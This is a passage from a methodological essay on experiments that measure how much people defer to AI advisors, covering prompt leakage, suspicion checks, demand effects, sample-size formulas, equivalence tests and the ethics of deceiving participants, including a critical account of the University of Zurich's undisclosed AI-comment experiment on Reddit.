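Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, people's reluctance to say "I don't know" can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants had little way of knowing that the tool was unreliable. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile for anyone who thought they were more than 50% likely to be right. People with the AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, so given that confidence, answering was the better choice. The experiments show that wrong advice from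 an AI harms people's accuracy and leaves them overconfident, but not that people trusted the AI more than they had reason to at the time.

### Language models held to a position

A language model can hold a real conversation without a human operator who may be tired or know what the experiment is testing. Several of the experiments described earlier, such as those by Jones and colleagues and by Greubel and colleagues, kept control by assigning the model a position to argue for. The instructions fix the position, the tone and perhaps the length, but the model generates the wording, the order of the arguments and often the arguments themselves, so it may reply differently to identical messages.

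The instructions may also have unintended effects. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes a test of language models' moral preferences in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' choices. In other tests, trivial formatting changes shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. This evidence comes from psychological tests of models, and a clear instruction to argue for one side should be more robust than a choice between two finely balanced dilemmas. But differences in wording between conditions may still change more than the experimenter intended. For example, an instruction to "recommend A warmly" might also produce longer replies or more arguments than "recommend A". Experimenters can partly guard against this by writing several versions of each instruction and checking that they give similar results.

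The commonest failure is probably leakage, in which the model provides something that the condition was supposed to leave out. A model told to recommend an option without giving reasons may still give one when a participant asks "Why?". A model told to discuss gardening may comment on the participant's politics if the participant brings the subject up. Leakage makes conditions more alike. If conversations that leak are as persuasive as those that were meant to contain an argument, then

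observed effect of the argument = (1 − leakage rate) × true effect

If the argument moves people 10 points and 30% of the "no reasons" conversations contain it anyway, the measured effect will be only 7 points. An experimenter might take this as evidence of deference, because removing the reasons seemed to make little difference.

Dropping the conversations that leaked can bias the results further. The participants who got reasons out of the model are those who asked for them, and they may have been the most sceptical. Without them, the "no reasons" group would contain too many people who accept advice readily. It is better to keep all participants in their randomly assigned groups and report the leakage rate. Dividing the observed effect by (1 − leakage rate) then estimates the true effect, but strictly only for people who would not have prompted a leak.

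Preventing leaks is better still. Dahlbäck and colleagues thought it extremely difficult for a person to play an advisor with limited abilities consistently, and suggested that a program should impose the limits by filtering what users typed. Experimenters can now filter a model's output with a second program that screens each reply and requests a new one if it breaks the rules. Screening takes time, so they should apply it in every condition, including those with nothing to remove.

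The company that runs a model may also update it without warning during an experiment. Lin lists model versions among the technical artefacts that researchers can mistake for psychological effects. Greubel and colleagues ran their conditions on different days, so an update could have looked like a difference between the neutral chatbot and the bank's. An update was less likely to distort their main result, which compared the two sides within each condition, because it would have affected both sides alike.

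Running all conditions at the same time protects every comparison between them from changes in the model. Experimenters can also use their own copy of a model, which nobody else can alter. If they have to use a company's service, they should request a fixed version where one is available, record the version with each conversation, and send the same test messages every day to check whether the model's replies change.

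None of these precautions shows what participants read, so experimenters need to check the transcripts. Park and colleagues recommend logging system events such as delays and false statements along with the conversation. Someone who doesn't know which condition a transcript came from can record whether the model kept to its side, conceded a point, gave an argument it wasn't supposed to give or made something up. Even if none of 60 randomly chosen transcripts contains a leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, and it takes 300 clean transcripts to bring that limit down to 1%.

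Another language model can read thousands of transcripts quickly, but experimenters should compare its judgments with people's before relying on them. Marcoccia and colleagues planned to use GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to confirm which answers amounted to "I don't know". Both models were unreliable at this apparently simple task, so the researchers used two human coders instead.

### Matching the method to the question

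| Question | Method | What the experimenter fixes | What is left to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far does a recommendation or a particular argument move people? | Script or recording, in several versions | Every word and the timing | How well the text fits each participant's own reasons |
| What does a conversation tailored to the participant add? | Live language model, compared with its recorded side of someone else's conversation | The arguments and their wording within each pair | The arguments from one pair to the next |
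| Do people follow an AI that argues for the wrong answer as readily as one that argues for the right answer? | Language model with its side chosen at random | The side and the instructions | Wording, choice of arguments, concessions and leaks |
| Does pressure from other people add to an AI's influence? | Confederates who follow or reject the AI's advice | Their answers, the order and whether they agree | Tone, expression and reactions to the participant |
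| Does it matter whether people think a live advisor is a machine? | Hidden operator who doesn't know what each participant believes | The operator, the recommendation and the rules for replying | Wording, pace, mood and fatigue |
| How would people respond to a system that doesn't exist yet? | Hidden operator with limits on what they perceive as well as what they say | The system's supposed abilities | Errors, delays and any human understanding that gets past the limits |

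## Checking belief in the advisor, rival explanations and sample size

Transcripts show what an advisor told participants, but not whether participants believed in the advisor or why they changed their answers. Some may have thought the "AI" was fake. Others may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to find, or may have changed their answers anyway. These problems can arise with any baseline, and experimenters can check for each.

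### Suspicion that the advisor is fake

Participants who doubt the cover story have reason to treat the advice as weaker evidence. In the earlier example, a person is 60% sure of A and hears "B" from an AI they believe is 80% accurate, so their confidence in A should fall to 27%. If they think there is an even chance that the AI is a sham giving random answers, its expected accuracy is only 65%, and their confidence should fall only to 45%. Suspicion therefore tends to look like resistance to advice in the data, because participants change their confidence less and more of them don't change it at all.

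Experimenters usually ask about suspicion at the end, because asking earlier could create the doubt they want to measure. They can start with a broad question about what the study was for, then ask whether anything seemed odd, and only then ask whether the participant believed the advice came from an AI. *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* found that admitting the deception to some participants before asking did not increase the suspicion they reported. The study was testing a common worry that such questions alert people to the deception and lead them to claim they were suspicious all along.

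Underreporting is probably the bigger problem, since people who see through a deception often don't say so. They tend to be somewhat more open on a computer than face to face, and when a correct guess about the study's purpose earns a small reward. Researchers don't always publish the answers, either. The Association for Psychological Science's *Does Psychology Need More Effective Suspicion Probes?* reports that only 77% of the papers known to have asked participants about suspicion gave the results, and 30% discussed how they scored the answers.

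The evidence on how much suspicion matters is mixed. According to the Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive*, Krasnow and colleagues compared suspicious and credulous participants on several tasks and found no clear differences. Their Bayesian analysis found "no effect" over 30 times more likely than an effect. Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) reviewed earlier psychology experiments and concluded that the experience of deception breeds suspicion, which affects the judgments of a non-negligible number of people. Neither finding settles the matter for experiments on advice, because doubts about an advisor bear directly on how far a person should follow it, even if doubts about a cover story may be irrelevant to many tasks.

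### Why experimenters should keep the doubters

Excluding participants who saw through the deception can make two conditions look different when they aren't. Suppose half of participants are trusting and give any advisor a weight of 0.5, while the other half are sceptical and give any advisor 0.2. The average weight is then 0.35 for both a real AI and a random advisor. But the random advisor gives stranger advice, so 60% of the sceptics and 10% of the trusting people who meet it call it fake, compared with 10% of each type for the real AI. After these doubters are excluded, the average is still 0.35 for the real AI but rises to 0.41 for the random advisor, because the exclusion removed most of the sceptics from that group.

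Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) give a real example in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. They asked people whether they would vote to keep a state judge in office, and told some of them that Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. It seemed to raise support by 0.26 points among people who saw the judge's politics as close to their own, and to lower it by 0.46 among everyone else. The last two figures are misleading because the endorsement made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to the judge after reading it were more conservative than those who felt close without it.

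The mistake is common. Montgomery and colleagues found that 46.7% of 75 experiments in leading political science journals had dropped participants or adjusted the analysis using something the treatment could have affected. The trolley studies did this by keeping only people who remembered the advisor and the advice.

It is safer to keep everyone in the analysis, report how many people doubted the advisor in each condition, and use a pilot study to find a cover story that people believe. Experimenters who want to compare sceptics with trusting people can measure general attitudes to AI before assigning anyone to a condition. But Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* that questions asked beforehand may change how people respond to the treatment. Asking them in a separate survey some days earlier should reduce that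 risk.

### Guessing what the experimenter wants

A demand effect occurs when participants work out what the experimenter expects and adjust their answers to fit. It biases a comparison when the hypothesis is easier to guess or act on in one condition than in the other, as in a comparison of a debunking conversation with an off-topic one. Demand effects matter less when comparing recommendations with and without reasons, because both make it obvious which way participants are expected to change their answers.

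Experimenters can test for the problem by revealing the hypothesis to a random half of each group:

change due to demand = (AI result − baseline result, hypothesis revealed) − (AI result − baseline result, hypothesis not revealed)

*Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) applied this method to five political science experiments with over 12,000 participants. Without being told the hypothesis, 33% of people picked the right one from a list. Revealing it raised that share but did not detectably change the experiments' results. Offering people 25 cents to confirm the hypothesis changed some results, but not the average across experiments. Many participants could not identify a hypothesis they had read minutes earlier, so inattention may partly explain why revealing it had no detectable effect.

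Other estimates are also small on average. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately signalled what they expected in 11 standard tasks and estimated effects averaging 0.13 standard deviations. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies and found an average of 0.21. However, the likely effect in a new study ranged from −0.46 to 0.89, so demand can hide a real effect or produce a false one.

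*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) included a moral dilemma about a vet who infects animals to develop medicines. When the instructions said that the experimenters expected people to be more likely to quit the job, 58% of participants chose to quit, compared with 53% when the instructions said "less likely" and 55% when they gave no expectation. Across the three experiments, the cues shifted answers by an average of 0.07 standard deviations in one direction and 0.05 in the other, neither distinguishable from zero.

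These averages include people who ignored the cue. In another of the experiments, participants divided a dollar with a stranger. A cue indicating that the experimenters expected generosity raised the share of people who thought this was the hypothesis from 14% to 57%, and raised giving by 0.13 standard deviations. If the cue worked only by changing that belief, its effect on the people whose belief it changed was about 0.13 / 0.43 = 0.30 standard deviations. The estimate is very uncertain, but it shows that a cue with a small average effect could have a larger effect on attentive participants.

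Blunter cues can have more influence. Woodley and colleagues report that telling participants "You will do us a favor if you do X" shifted behaviour by 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations in the earlier tasks of de Quidt and colleagues. However, in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) gave strong cues in opposite directions to the two sides of a comparison, and this did not eliminate or reverse the differences they were studying. A chatbot that argues for one answer over several minutes may be closer to a blunt request than to a sentence in the instructions, but none of these experiments tested such a chatbot.

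In a 2026 review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects. This is reasonable for large effects, since demand is unlikely to explain why a chatbot's randomly chosen side shifted investors' choices by 53 percentage points. But comparisons between baselines often depend on small differences. In the laptop experiment, a demand effect of 0.13 standard deviations would be between 4 and 5 points on the answer scale, more than the 3-point difference between giving good reasons and giving none.

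### Second thoughts and regression to the mean

Some people change their answers simply because they get a second chance, and extreme first answers tend to be followed by less extreme ones. If the average and spread of answers stay the same, and r is the correlation between people's first and second answers, then

expected second answer = average + r × (first answer − average)

Suppose the average is 50 and r is 0.8. People who first say 80 will say 74 on average the second time, without any advice. If an advisor had recommended 50, they would appear to have given its advice a weight of (74 − 80) / (50 − 80) = 0.2. A competent advisor is especially likely to seem influential in this way, because its answers will often lie between people's extreme guesses and the average.

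To measure the drift, an experimenter needs a group that answers twice without seeing advice. The computer can still generate advice for this group in the usual way. The experimenter can then calculate the weight that people appear to give to this hidden advice, and any systematic movement towards it is drift.

The group without advice must answer under the same conditions as the others, with the same delay, the same reminder of their first answers and the same effort needed to change an answer. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, general practitioners had to retype their estimates even to keep them, so that nobody kept an answer just to save effort. If the group without advice could keep an answer with a single click, its answers would probably drift less, and the experimenter would mistake the difference for an effect of the advice.

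### People who leave before the end

An AI that keeps contradicting people may drive away those who disagree most. Those who remain are easier to persuade, so the AI looks more influential than it is. The first sign is a difference in completion rates between groups, and Montgomery and colleagues note that such differences are common in online experiments. Equal rates can still hide the problem, because people may leave one group out of annoyance and the other out of boredom. Experimenters should also compare the first answers and backgrounds of the people who finish in each group.

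Experimenters can also calculate how much the people who dropped out could change the result. Suppose an experimenter assigns 400 people to each group. Everyone in the group without advice finishes, and 10% change their answers. In the AI group only 320 finish, and 40% of those change their answers, so the effect appears to be 30 percentage points. If none of the 80 missing people would have changed their answers, the true figure for the AI group is 128 out of 400, or 32%. If all 80 would have, it is 208 out of 400, or 52%. The effect could therefore be anywhere from 22 to 42 points. The AI clearly had an influence, but because of the dropout, the experimenter couldn't tell whether it had more influence than a baseline with an effect of 25 points.

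Assigning people to conditions as late as possible, after they have given their first answers, reduces the risk that dropouts will unbalance the groups, because anyone who leaves before then hasn't been assigned to a group.

### Distance and learning

Random advice may also be closer to people's first answers, or farther from them, than a competent AI's advice. The 157 doctors in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* moved 0.67 percentage points on average for each extra point of distance, and slightly less at long distances. Plotting movement against distance for each advisor shows whether people respond differently to the two advisors at the same distance, or only because one gave more distant advice.

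The plot also avoids a problem with the weight of advice, which is erratic when the advice is close to the first answer. A person who goes from 40 to 43 after seeing 41 gets a weight of 3. Dropping first answers that equal the advice, which made up 7% of the doctors' responses, can also bias a comparison of advisors. It removes people who already had the right answer if the advisor is an accurate AI, but people who happened to match an arbitrary number if the advisor is random.

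When participants answer many questions, they may learn that an advisor is poor. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* cites a general-knowledge experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which participants could judge their advisor only from feedback. Participants gave a good advisor an average weight of 0.52 and a poor one 0.26. An average over all questions can hide this learning. If the weight on a random advisor falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.1, the average is 0.3, which looks like mild but persistent deference. Experimenters should therefore report influence question by question. The first question shows how people respond to an advisor's reputation before they have any experience of its advice.

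### How many participants an experiment needs

The required number depends on the smallest effect the experimenter wants to detect. Call this d, measured in standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting it (the experiment's power) with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect,

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations therefore requires 392 people per group, or 784 in total. With about 40 people per group, as in the experiment by Venerina and colleagues, the smallest effect that would be detected 80% of the time is about 0.63 standard deviations.

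Many questions about baselines require more people, because they concern a difference between two differences. An experimenter might ask, for example, whether removing the reasons weakens an AI's influence more than a human's. This comparison involves four averages instead of two, which doubles the variance of the estimate:

people per group = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.2 takes 784 people in each of the four groups, or 3,136 in total, four times as many as the simple comparison. If removing the reasons lowers the AI's influence by 0.2 and the human's by 0.1, the difference to detect is 0.1, and the total rises to 12,544. The test for demand effects has the same structure, so a small study that finds no demand effect is weak evidence that there isn't one.

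Recording first answers can reduce the number of people required. If first and final answers correlate at r within each group, adjusting for the first answers multiplies the required number by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, it falls from 392 people per group to about 141.

Asking each person more questions increases the effective sample size by less than the number of added answers. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that treating related observations as independent makes results look more significant than they are. If 100 people each answer 10 questions, and the correlation between two answers from the same person is 0.3, then for a comparison between groups of people, the 1,000 answers are equivalent to only 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 270, independent answers.

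### Showing that two advisors have the same effect

Before claiming that a real AI does no better than a baseline, an experimenter needs an equivalence test. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The usual method then tests whether the true difference is above the negative margin and below the positive one. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between those two limits.

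Suppose people give a real AI an average weight of 0.38 and a random advisor with the same description 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.35 in each group. The experimenter has chosen an equivalence margin of 0.07. With 100 people per group, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.06 to 0.10. The difference isn't significant, but the interval extends beyond the margin, so the result is inconclusive. With 400 people per group and the same averages, the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.06, and the experimenter can call the two advisors equivalent within that margin.

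If two advisors have the same effect, showing this with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations and 80% power takes about 428 people per group. Woodley and colleagues had about 250 per group, which they acknowledged was somewhat too few. By the same calculation, each of their experiments had only about 45% power. They therefore pooled all three, and the pooled demand effects passed the equivalence test with a margin of 0.2. The effect of the cues to do more of something would have failed with a margin of 0.1, since its interval extends to about 0.17. Because the result depends on the margin, experimenters should choose the margin before seeing the data and explain why a smaller difference wouldn't matter.

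### A checklist for judging a published study

A missing check matters only if the problem it would have detected could have produced the reported result. For example, a study without a control group that answers twice with no advice can still compare two forms of advice, because drift in answers should affect both equally.

| Question to ask | Fault it catches | How the fault shows in the data |
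|---|---|---|
| Did participants believe the advisor was what the experimenters said it was? | Suspicion | Little movement, many unchanged answers, more doubters in one condition |
| Does the analysis include everyone assigned to each condition? | Bias from exclusions | Results that change when the excluded people return |
| Could people guess the hypothesis more easily in one condition? | Demand effects | A larger effect among people who know the hypothesis |
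| Did one group answer twice without advice? | Second thoughts and regression to the mean | Movement without advice, especially from extreme first answers |
| Did similar numbers and kinds of people finish in each condition? | Unequal dropout | Different completion rates, or finishers whose first answers differ |
| Was the advice equally far from people's first answers? | Distance mistaken for trust | A difference between advisors that vanishes at equal distances |
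| Does influence change from question to question? | Learning that the advisor is poor | A steady decline, steeper with feedback |
| Did the advisor behave as planned throughout? | Operator errors, leaked arguments or model updates | Transcripts that break the rules, or results that shift between dates |
| Was the sample large enough for the comparison behind the main claim? | Low power, or related answers counted as independent | Wide intervals, or a sample size given in answers instead of people |
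| Does a claim of "no difference" rest on an equivalence test? | Lack of evidence mistaken for evidence of no effect | An interval that includes differences large enough to matter |

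## Deception, consent and harm to participants

Many of the experiments described so far misled participants about who was advising them, how good the advice was or what the study was for. This deception may harm participants who believe it, and it can also distort the results if participants doubt it. Both the amount of harm and the need for deception depend on what participants falsely believe.

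### Four false beliefs

When a hidden operator poses as an AI, the main risk is to privacy. Participants may tell a machine about a debt or an illness that they would hide from a person. Experimenters can remove most of this risk by telling participants beforehand that researchers will read the conversations. They need the deception if the system they want to study doesn't exist yet, or if they want to vary what participants believe about the advisor while keeping the advisor the same. Otherwise, a language model can usually replace the operator.

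When an AI poses as a person, participants may sympathise with someone who doesn't exist or rely on experiences that nobody had. Those who find out may also become warier of real strangers. Experimenters need this deception only to learn how people respond to an AI they take for a human. They can compare advice written by people with advice written by an AI by leaving the source uncertain.

When random advice is presented as expert, participants may lose money by following it or leave the study still believing it. This deception is the hardest to replace, because people who know that a recommendation is random have no reason to defer to it. The robot in the drone-strike experiments told participants that it could make mistakes, but not that its verdicts were unrelated to the photographs. Telling them this would have changed what the experiments measured.

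A false account of the study's purpose usually does the least harm, since people rarely act on it later. But it can hide a reason to refuse. Someone may be willing to join "a study of current affairs" but not one in which a chatbot tries to change their mind about abortion. Experimenters also gain little from lying about the purpose. Mummolo and Peterson found that revealing the hypothesis did not detectably change their results, so a vague but true description, such as "a study of how people make decisions", is often enough.

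### American rules on deception

The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study has significant expected scientific, educational or applied value and no effective honest method is feasible. Psychologists must not deceive participants about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain any deception as early as they can, preferably when the participant finishes taking part and at the latest when data collection ends, and let participants withdraw their data.

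The requirement to look for an honest method before deceiving participants rules out some uses of random advice. An experimenter who only wants to measure anchoring can tell participants that a number is arbitrary, and therefore has no grounds for presenting it as advice.

The APA is revising its ethics code, and its *Ethics Committee Presents* lists a session on the current draft in August 2026. A draft from December 2024 kept the requirement to look for a method without deception but no longer required the study's value to be "significant". It also added that psychologists who study a community should seek permission from its leaders.

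The Common Rule is the US government's policy on research with human participants. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), it covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so a company that tests its own chatbot at its own expense may fall outside it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) exempts "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance to take part. These interventions must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have significant lasting ill effects, and the researcher must have no reason to think participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. The study must also meet one of three privacy conditions, for example by recording answers anonymously.

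A study that deceives people about its nature or purpose qualifies only if they authorise the deception by agreeing to take part after learning that they will be unaware of, or misled about, what the research involves. They don't need to know what the deception will be.

In one example from an advisory committee's guidance, published by the US health department, HHS (2017), restaurant customers agree to fill in a survey after their meal, knowing that the researchers will reveal some aspects of the study only at the end. The restaurant suggests a service charge to only some of them, and the study qualifies. In another example, students agree to try a simulated dating app, also knowing that researchers are withholding something, and a member of the research team posing as a prospective date rejects them. This study doesn't qualify, because many students would feel ashamed or humiliated, both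 at the time and when they learned the truth.

By these standards, the laptop-selling experiment would probably qualify if participants had agreed to be misled. The drone-strike experiments are more doubtful, because the experimenters showed people pictures of children and of strike damage. The guidance also interprets "brief" as a few minutes to a few hours on a single day, which would exclude five days of friendly chats with an AI companion. A study outside the exemption can still go ahead, but an ethics committee has to review it.

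### Random advice about things that matter

Garfinkel's students brought real personal problems to the supposed counsellor, and one concluded from random answers that he should leave university and join the air force. Experimenters can avoid this risk by giving participants invented problems, although people may take less care over them.

Invented options work well in experiments on money because participants can't act on false beliefs about them outside the study. This applies to someone who wrongly believes that "Provider A" is the cheaper fund in the study by Greubel and colleagues, and to the charities and funds that Google DeepMind invented for its persuasion tests. Experimenters can also repay what participants lose. In Study 2 by Marcoccia and colleagues, paid participants with access to the misleading AI lost about 30 cents more over six questions than those without it, so full compensation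 would have been cheap.

Harm is harder to avoid in studies of health advice. Sergeeva and colleagues used real health claims, and plausible explanations shifted participants' average belief about three of them from right to wrong. Participants in such a study need the correct answer to each question, not just a general statement that some of the advice was wrong. Using an imaginary disease would remove the danger, but participants would then lack the knowledge that helps people resist bad advice, so the study would probably exaggerate the advisor's influence.

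Many political and moral questions have no agreed answer that the experimenter can give participants afterwards. Choosing the AI's side at random pushes about as many people one way as the other, so the study may hardly affect the overall balance of opinion. But a participant could still vote differently because of the side the AI was assigned. Experimenters can reduce this risk by avoiding live issues shortly before a vote and by showing everyone the opposing case at the end.

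### What debriefing can undo

Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the study was about and correcting any false beliefs it gave them. Athabasca University's *Principle H*, a teaching page on research ethics, describes the aims of debriefing as increasing participants' understanding and removing possible harmful effects of deception.

Telling participants that they were misled may not correct the false beliefs this created. In a 1975 experiment, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave people false feedback on how well they could tell real suicide notes from fake ones, then explained that the scores had been fixed in advance. People who had been told they did well still rated their ability higher than people who had been told they did badly. A fuller debriefing, which explained how an impression can persist after the evidence for it is discredited, generally removed these false beliefs.

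Advice that comes with arguments may be harder to undo than a bare recommendation. An investor who learns that chance decided which fund the chatbot promoted has lost a reason to trust it, but may still remember its points about fees and find them convincing. The debriefing therefore has to address the arguments as well as explain how the advice was chosen. Without correction, the effects can last. In the experiment by Rabb and colleagues, about half of the AI's effect on belief remained a month later. That AI argued against conspiracy theories, so the lasting effect was welcome, but an experimenter who used false claims to measure persistence would have to leave participants misinformed until the follow-up.

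A debriefing on the final screen also misses people who leave early, but experimenters who recruit through an online platform can send the correction to everyone who started. Letting people withdraw their data can bias the results, because those who feel most foolish about following the advisor may be the most likely to withdraw. Experimenters have to respect those requests, but they can report how many came from each condition.

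### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, told users that researchers had been experimenting on them with AI accounts. People who are debriefed normally already know that they were in a study. Users of the forum post opinions, invite counterarguments and mark any reply that changes their view. The experiment took place between November 2024 and March 2025, according to Willison (2025) in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The forum had over 3.8 million members, and the AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

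The moderators' announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), describes AI accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. To personalise some replies, the researchers had another language model guess the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. iAfrica reports that the AI's instructions falsely stated that users had given informed consent.

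The University of Zurich researchers, who asked to remain anonymous, admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologised. They said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), opens with experts' warnings that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion.

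The moderators replied that important research doesn't require experimenting on people without their consent, and that they would have refused permission. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their approved plan to personalised ones without first consulting the ethics commission. Other critics pointed to the harm to the forum. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, who asked whether users would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. A debriefing can't easily repair this harm, because telling users about the bots makes them suspicious.

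The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, including coordination with communities before experiments. Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers did not follow some of the commission's recommendations. The university at first defended publication, saying that the project yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and that the researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* adds that the researchers apologised for the discomfort they caused and permanently stopped using the data.

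The defence has some merit. The researchers wrote that users never raised concerns that AI had generated the comments, and they could not have learned this from people who had been warned about AI. But this supports leaving the AI comments unlabelled, not experimenting on people who had no chance to refuse. The researchers could have recruited volunteers for a discussion forum and told them they might be misled about the other members. The volunteers would probably have been more suspicious than ordinary Reddit users, a real loss but a modest one compared with overriding the wishes of a whole community.

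The study would not have met American standards either. The APA's code lets psychologists observe public behaviour without consent in some circumstances, but posting replies to change people's minds is more than observation. The Common Rule's exemption requires prior agreement, and HHS guidance rules out even videotaping pedestrians while changing the timing of a crossing signal without their prior agreement.

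The lack of consent might have been easier to defend if the results had been more informative. According to iAfrica, the draft reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. But an AI that claims to have survived a rape may persuade people through that claim as well as through its arguments, and a comparison with human commenters can't separate the two effects. The moderators noted that OpenAI had recently tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its users. Such a test can show how convincing other readers find an AI's argument, but not whether it would have changed the original poster's mind.

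### The case for never deceiving participants

Experimental economists generally rule out deception. They pay participants according to the choices participants make, and the payments lose their purpose if people suspect that the experimenter won't follow the stated rules. Laboratories also share a pool of participants, so deception in one may damage the results of others.

Opponents of a ban on deception reply that the evidence for such damage is mixed, as the research on suspicion shows, and that experimenters can't study some questions without deception. For example, they can't tell participants that an advisor is random and also observe how people treat it when they think it competent. A ban also does little to protect participants from other harms, because an honest experiment can still distress them. Yet it rules out harmless lies about the purpose of a survey.

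Economists usually distinguish between saying something false and leaving something out. The investors in the study by Greubel and colleagues did not know that the chatbot had instructions to promote a particular provider. Participants may feel just as misled by an omission like this as by a lie. The distinction matters less under the Common Rule, because participants must authorise being left "unaware" as well as being misled.

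### Stating the odds

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues left people unsure who had written their advice without telling them anything false. The 1,817 participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, earning 50 pence for each point. Some first read advice that encouraged either honesty or lying. Half of the advice texts came from other participants and half from GPT-J, a language model trained further on texts written by participants.

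In the "transparent" conditions, people learned who or what had written the advice. In the "opaque" conditions, they read that either a participant or an algorithm had written it, with a 50% chance of each. Leib and colleagues stated the odds because people who heard nothing about the source would probably have assumed that a person wrote the advice.

Honest reports would average 3.5. People who received no advice reported 3.98 on average, so some were already lying. In the opaque conditions, the average was 4.59 after AI advice to lie and 4.58 after human advice to lie. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect. When asked who had written their advice, 401 of 803 people guessed correctly, almost exactly what chance would produce. The statement of the odds was therefore true, and people's beliefs about the source could not easily distort the comparison between human and AI texts.

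Telling participants that an AI had written the advice to lie also made little difference. The average report was 4.61 with this disclosure and 4.59 without it. Leib and colleagues conclude that transparency doesn't alter behaviour, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.24 to 0.29. The advice raised reports by 0.61, so disclosure could have weakened or strengthened its effect by more than a third.

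Leib and colleagues told the human advisors that a few of them would earn £3 if a reader acted as they advised, but the die rolls were private, so nobody could check whether readers had done so. To keep the promise, the researchers ran a small extra session in which four readers saw the roll on a computer screen, and used the results to pay the advisors. However, the advisors were not allowed to tell readers that their pay depended on what the reader did.

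The same method could make studies with a random advisor more honest. An experimenter could truthfully tell everyone that there is a 50% chance that their advisor is an AI with 80% accuracy and a 50% chance that it is guessing between two options. Both groups would then have the same grounds for trust, but they would trust the advisor less, like participants who half suspect that an AI is a sham. In the earlier example, confidence in A should fall to 45% instead of 27%.

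Lowering the chance of random advice to 10% restores most of the trust, since confidence in A should then fall to 31%. But if the statement is true, only a tenth of participants can receive random advice, and unequal groups give less precise comparisons. With p for the share who receive random advice,

participants needed = participants needed with equal groups / (4 × p × (1 − p))

When p is 0.1, the experiment needs about 2.8 times as many people. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 2,180 participants instead of 784. Many online studies can afford to recruit that many to avoid making a false statement.

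Experimenters can also tell participants that chance decided which side a chatbot will argue for. Its choice of side then carries no information, though its arguments may. A second group could agree to possible deception without knowing how the side was chosen. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the chatbot's influence depends on people taking its choice as evidence. More generally, Athabasca University's *Principle E* suggests piloting a less deceptive version of a study to find out how much deception the study needs. If people respond the same way to an advisor when they know it might be random, the experimenter has no reason to hide that possibility.

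### Promising that nobody is lying

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* reports a donation experiment in which the researchers promised all participants that there was no deception. The final sample was 572 people, about a quarter of whom acted as advisors. The others decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The human advisors read that "you will indeed be speaking to a real human participant".

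Many participants didn't believe the experimenters' promise of honesty. Everyone who talked to the AI correctly thought it was an AI, but only 64% of those advised by a human thought they had talked to a human, and 60% of the human advisors thought their partner was human. Experimenters who make such a promise therefore still need to ask participants whether they thought their partner was a human or an AI.

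Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the experiment provided no evidence that either kind of advice changed how much real money people donated. But a rough 95% interval for the effect of AI advice, calculated from the reported statistics, runs from £10 less to £1 more than with no advice, so the AI could have reduced donations by as much as a third.

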